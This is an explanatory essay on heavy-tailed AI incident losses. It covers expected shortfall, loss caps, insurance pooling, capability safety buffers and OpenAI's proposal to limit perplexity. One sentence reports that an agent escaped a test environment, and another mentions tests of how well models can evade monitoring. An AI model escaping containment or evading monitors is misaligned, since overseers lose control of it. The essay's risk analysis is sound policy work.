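A percentile is a poor guide to how much money an insurer needs, because it doesn't measure the size of the losses above it. Expected shortfall, also called tail value at risk or CVaR, includes those losses by taking the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. Both distributions in the example have a 99th percentile of $10 million, but under the lognormal, the worst 1 percent of incidents cost $26 million on average.

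For a power law with tail exponent a above 1, expected shortfall is a/(a − 1) times the loss at the chosen percentile. If the 99th percentile loss is $10 million, expected shortfall is $30 million at a = 1.5 and $110 million at a = 1.1. At a = 0.85, it is infinite because the mean is infinite.

The problem is easy to miss because any finite list of losses has a finite average. If the losses had the typical sizes for a power law with an exponent of 0.85, the worst 1 percent would average about $38 million in a list of 1,000 incidents and $160 million in a list of 100,000. An insurer that updated its reserve as incidents accumulated would repeatedly find the old reserve too small, even though the risk had not changed.

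The premium formula in Xu and colleagues' paper on insuring AI agents adds a multiple of the expected loss to a multiple of the expected shortfall at 95 percent. Both terms would be infinite if losses followed an uncapped power law with an exponent of 0.85. The formula still gives a finite premium because each contract has a payout limit.

### Caps on losses

A cap makes the mean finite again. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb developed a version of this idea in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (2016). They argue that every loss has some maximum H, so an estimate of an infinite mean comes from ignoring that limit. Their method replaces each loss y with

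z = L − H·ln((H − y)/(H − L)),

where L is the smallest loss considered. This barely changes losses far below H, but it moves H itself to infinity. The analyst fits an ordinary heavy tail to z and then converts the result back into a finite mean for y.

The table uses a simpler method that counts any loss above the cap as equal to the cap. Averages are in millions of dollars per incident.

| Cap | Mean, lognormal | Mean, power law | Worst 1 percent, lognormal | Worst 1 percent, power law |
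|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.69 | 0.69 | 24 | 38 |
| $1 billion | 0.71 | 1.1 | 26 | 76 |
| $10 billion | 0.71 | 1.6 | 26 | 130 |
| $100 billion | 0.71 | 2.4 | 26 | 210 |
| $1 trillion | 0.71 | 3.5 | 26 | 320 |
| None | 0.71 | infinite | 26 | infinite |

The cap on losses is the main assumption under the power law but hardly matters under the lognormal. With a power law capped at $1 trillion, 69 percent of the mean comes from the part of losses above $1 billion, where there may be no data.

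An insurer knows its cap because the contract states it. With a policy limit of $100 million, both distributions give the same average cost. With a limit of $10 million, the lognormal gives a higher average cost than the other ($0.55 million against $0.41 million) because it has more medium-sized losses. An insurer that sells small policies may therefore care little about the far tail. But the policyholder, the victims or the government must still pay for damage above the limit. A regulator needs a cap on the harm itself, which is much harder to justify than a limit set by contract.

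### When pooling stops helping

Insurance works because many people share their losses. If losses are independent and have a finite variance, the uncertainty in the average loss falls with the square root of the number of people. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies this to software subscriptions, where a usage limit caps what each customer can cost. The provider holds enough money to keep the chance of a shortfall below a chosen level, and the reserve per customer falls as the number of customers grows.

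With a heavy enough tail and no cap, pooling makes things worse. Suppose that n companies each suffer one independent loss and share the total equally. Each pays more than y if the total exceeds n·y. With a heavy tail, the likeliest cause is a single loss above n·y, so the chance is about

n·S(ny) = n^(1−a)·S(y).

This chance falls as the pool grows if a is above 1, stays the same if a = 1, and rises if a is below 1. In the example, a company on its own has a 1 percent chance of losing more than $10 million. If 100 companies share their losses, each has about a 2 percent chance of paying more than $10 million under the power law, but only about a 0.02 percent chance under the lognormal.

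Losses with a common cause also limit the benefit of pooling, even if the tail is light. Xu and colleagues consider a shock, such as a faulty model update, that affects every customer at once with probability q. However many customers the insurer has, the variance of the average loss never falls below

q(1 − q)·(mean loss in a shock − mean loss otherwise)².

For example, suppose a shock has a 1 percent chance each year of raising the average cost per customer from $10,000 to $1 million. Even with a million customers, the standard deviation of the average cost stays at about $98,500, almost five times its mean. Such a shock is a realistic worry for AI because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments.

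Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need payout limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop in addition to accurate pricing. They distinguish paying for losses from preventing them. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, checks triggered by risky actions reduced expected shortfall at 95 percent by 72 percent. The researchers used their own rules to assign dollar losses in that test, so the size of the reduction is less certain than the principle that such checks reduce large losses.

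Trout and colleagues think insurers could cover ordinary AI failures with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates. For now, they recommend excluding accumulation risks that insurers cannot yet cover, such as losses from the failure of a model provider. For the largest disasters, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds (which pass losses to investors) and government backstops. They warn that $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. A cap based on direct damage could therefore be far too low.

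### Buffers for capability

AI developers face a similar problem when they decide how often to test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a target safety buffer of sixfold. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around risk reports and covers their timing and external review.

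The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for lighter evaluations throughout development. It also calls for a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in developers' assessments and for safeguards that may fail, but does not prescribe how large that margin should be.

A sixfold buffer with tests at every fourfold increase works if capability rises smoothly with effective compute and the developer can estimate effective compute in advance. But if a new training method is ten times as efficient as the developer believes, a planned fourfold step becomes a fortyfold one, and the model could pass through the whole buffer between two tests.

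The size of the buffer needed depends heavily on the tail of the distribution of capability jumps. The table uses the two curves fitted to the fifteen record gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index and converts points to time at 14 points a year.

| Acceptable chance of no warning | Buffer if gains are exponential | Buffer if gains follow a power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 points (10 months) | 26 points (22 months) |
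| 1 in 1,000 | 17 points (15 months) | 130 points (9 years) |

A buffer of 130 points would be more than two and a half times the total rise in the best score since GPT-4. No developer or regulator could realistically adopt it, so widening the buffer is not a practical defence against a very heavy tail.

Taking smaller steps is more practical. The fifteen gains are differences between public records, and a developer that tests a model repeatedly during training may see the same gain as several smaller ones. It can also measure how much a new method helps at a small scale before committing a full training budget. These precautions protect less well against abilities that appear only at full scale.

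### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a shared measure for setting such limits. Pachocki recommended perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. Developers would adopt common limits and not exceed one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea, proposing to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

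Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants all companies to accept the same limits, because a careful company acting alone would lose ground to its rivals. In September, after an agent had escaped from a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped both training and testing its strongest models, and it reports that this hurt its competitive position.

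Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's losses and published Anthropic's in return, but he objected to basing a limit on loss. His central point, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), is that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. For example, a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

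Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. According to Lorica, Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that they depend on each developer's data and method of dividing up text, but still considers them highly useful, at first for tracking one company's models over time. Ajeya Cotra of METR likewise called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on.

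Another weakness of a fixed buffer in loss is that the speed at which developers use it up can change. Cotra and Denain's calculations from OpenAI's record imply that a buffer of 0.02 would have lasted about eleven months at the rate before February 2026 and about seven weeks at the rate afterwards.

Kaplan is right that a safety limit needs an upper bound on capability, so a limit on loss is not enough by itself. It can still serve as one of several tripwires, since a very low loss is good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable. Faisal reports that Kaplan would combine a capability score measured after all training with tests of how well models can evade monitoring and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. The capability score would need its own margin, because revisions and measurement errors on the public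 index are often as large as the gain from one record to the next.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a different kind of margin, in which developers would wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced internal models for AI research. Developers wouldn't have to predict the size of the next jump, and they would have time to measure it before the new model could contribute to another one. The model could still cause other kinds of harm.

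### Planning when the data cannot decide

Underestimating the tail can cost far more than overestimating it. Even if each billion-dollar incident in the example cost exactly $1 billion, a safeguard that halved their number would be worth $100 million a year under the power law, but only $0.8 million under the lognormal. At a price of $5 million a year, buying the safeguard would waste about $4 million a year if the lognormal is right, while rejecting it would lose about $95 million a year if the power law is right. Henderson and colleagues used similar reasoning when they kept the pure power law as a worst case for cyber losses.

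Planning for the heavier tail can still be very expensive. If the safeguard cost $90 million a year, a planner who assumed the power law would buy it, but almost all of that money would be wasted if the lognormal were correct. Large capability buffers could also delay useful research for years, and the benefits of AI may be heavy-tailed too.

People can also justify almost any rule by what they assume about an unseen tail. Raising the assumed cap from $1 billion to $1 trillion more than triples the expected loss under the power law, without any new evidence. An advocate who wants a stricter rule can always choose a higher cap or a lower exponent, and an opponent can assume an equally speculative tail of benefits.

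Weighting the distributions by their probability avoids both extremes. A regulator who gives the power law a 10 percent chance of being right should expect a billion-dollar incident about every 47 years and pay up to about $11 million a year for the safeguard. The regulator should also update that probability as evidence arrives. Ten years without a billion-dollar loss would reduce it to about 1.5 percent. For cheap measures that are easy to reverse, such as incident reporting, regulators can reasonably plan for the heavier tail without this calculation. For expensive or permanent measures, they should assign explicit weights, and only to distributions that the existing data have not ruled out.

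Whoever sets a margin should publish the tail assumption with it. A complete statement gives the size of the margin, its chance of failure, the expected number of events, the distribution and its exponent, any cap, and the margin required under the best rival distribution. For the example, it could read: "A reserve of $34 billion would cover the worst incident of the year in 99 years out of 100. This assumes 1,000 independent incidents a year and an uncapped power law with a tail exponent of 0.85 above $44,000. Under a lognormal with the same median and 99th percentile, $460 million would be enough."
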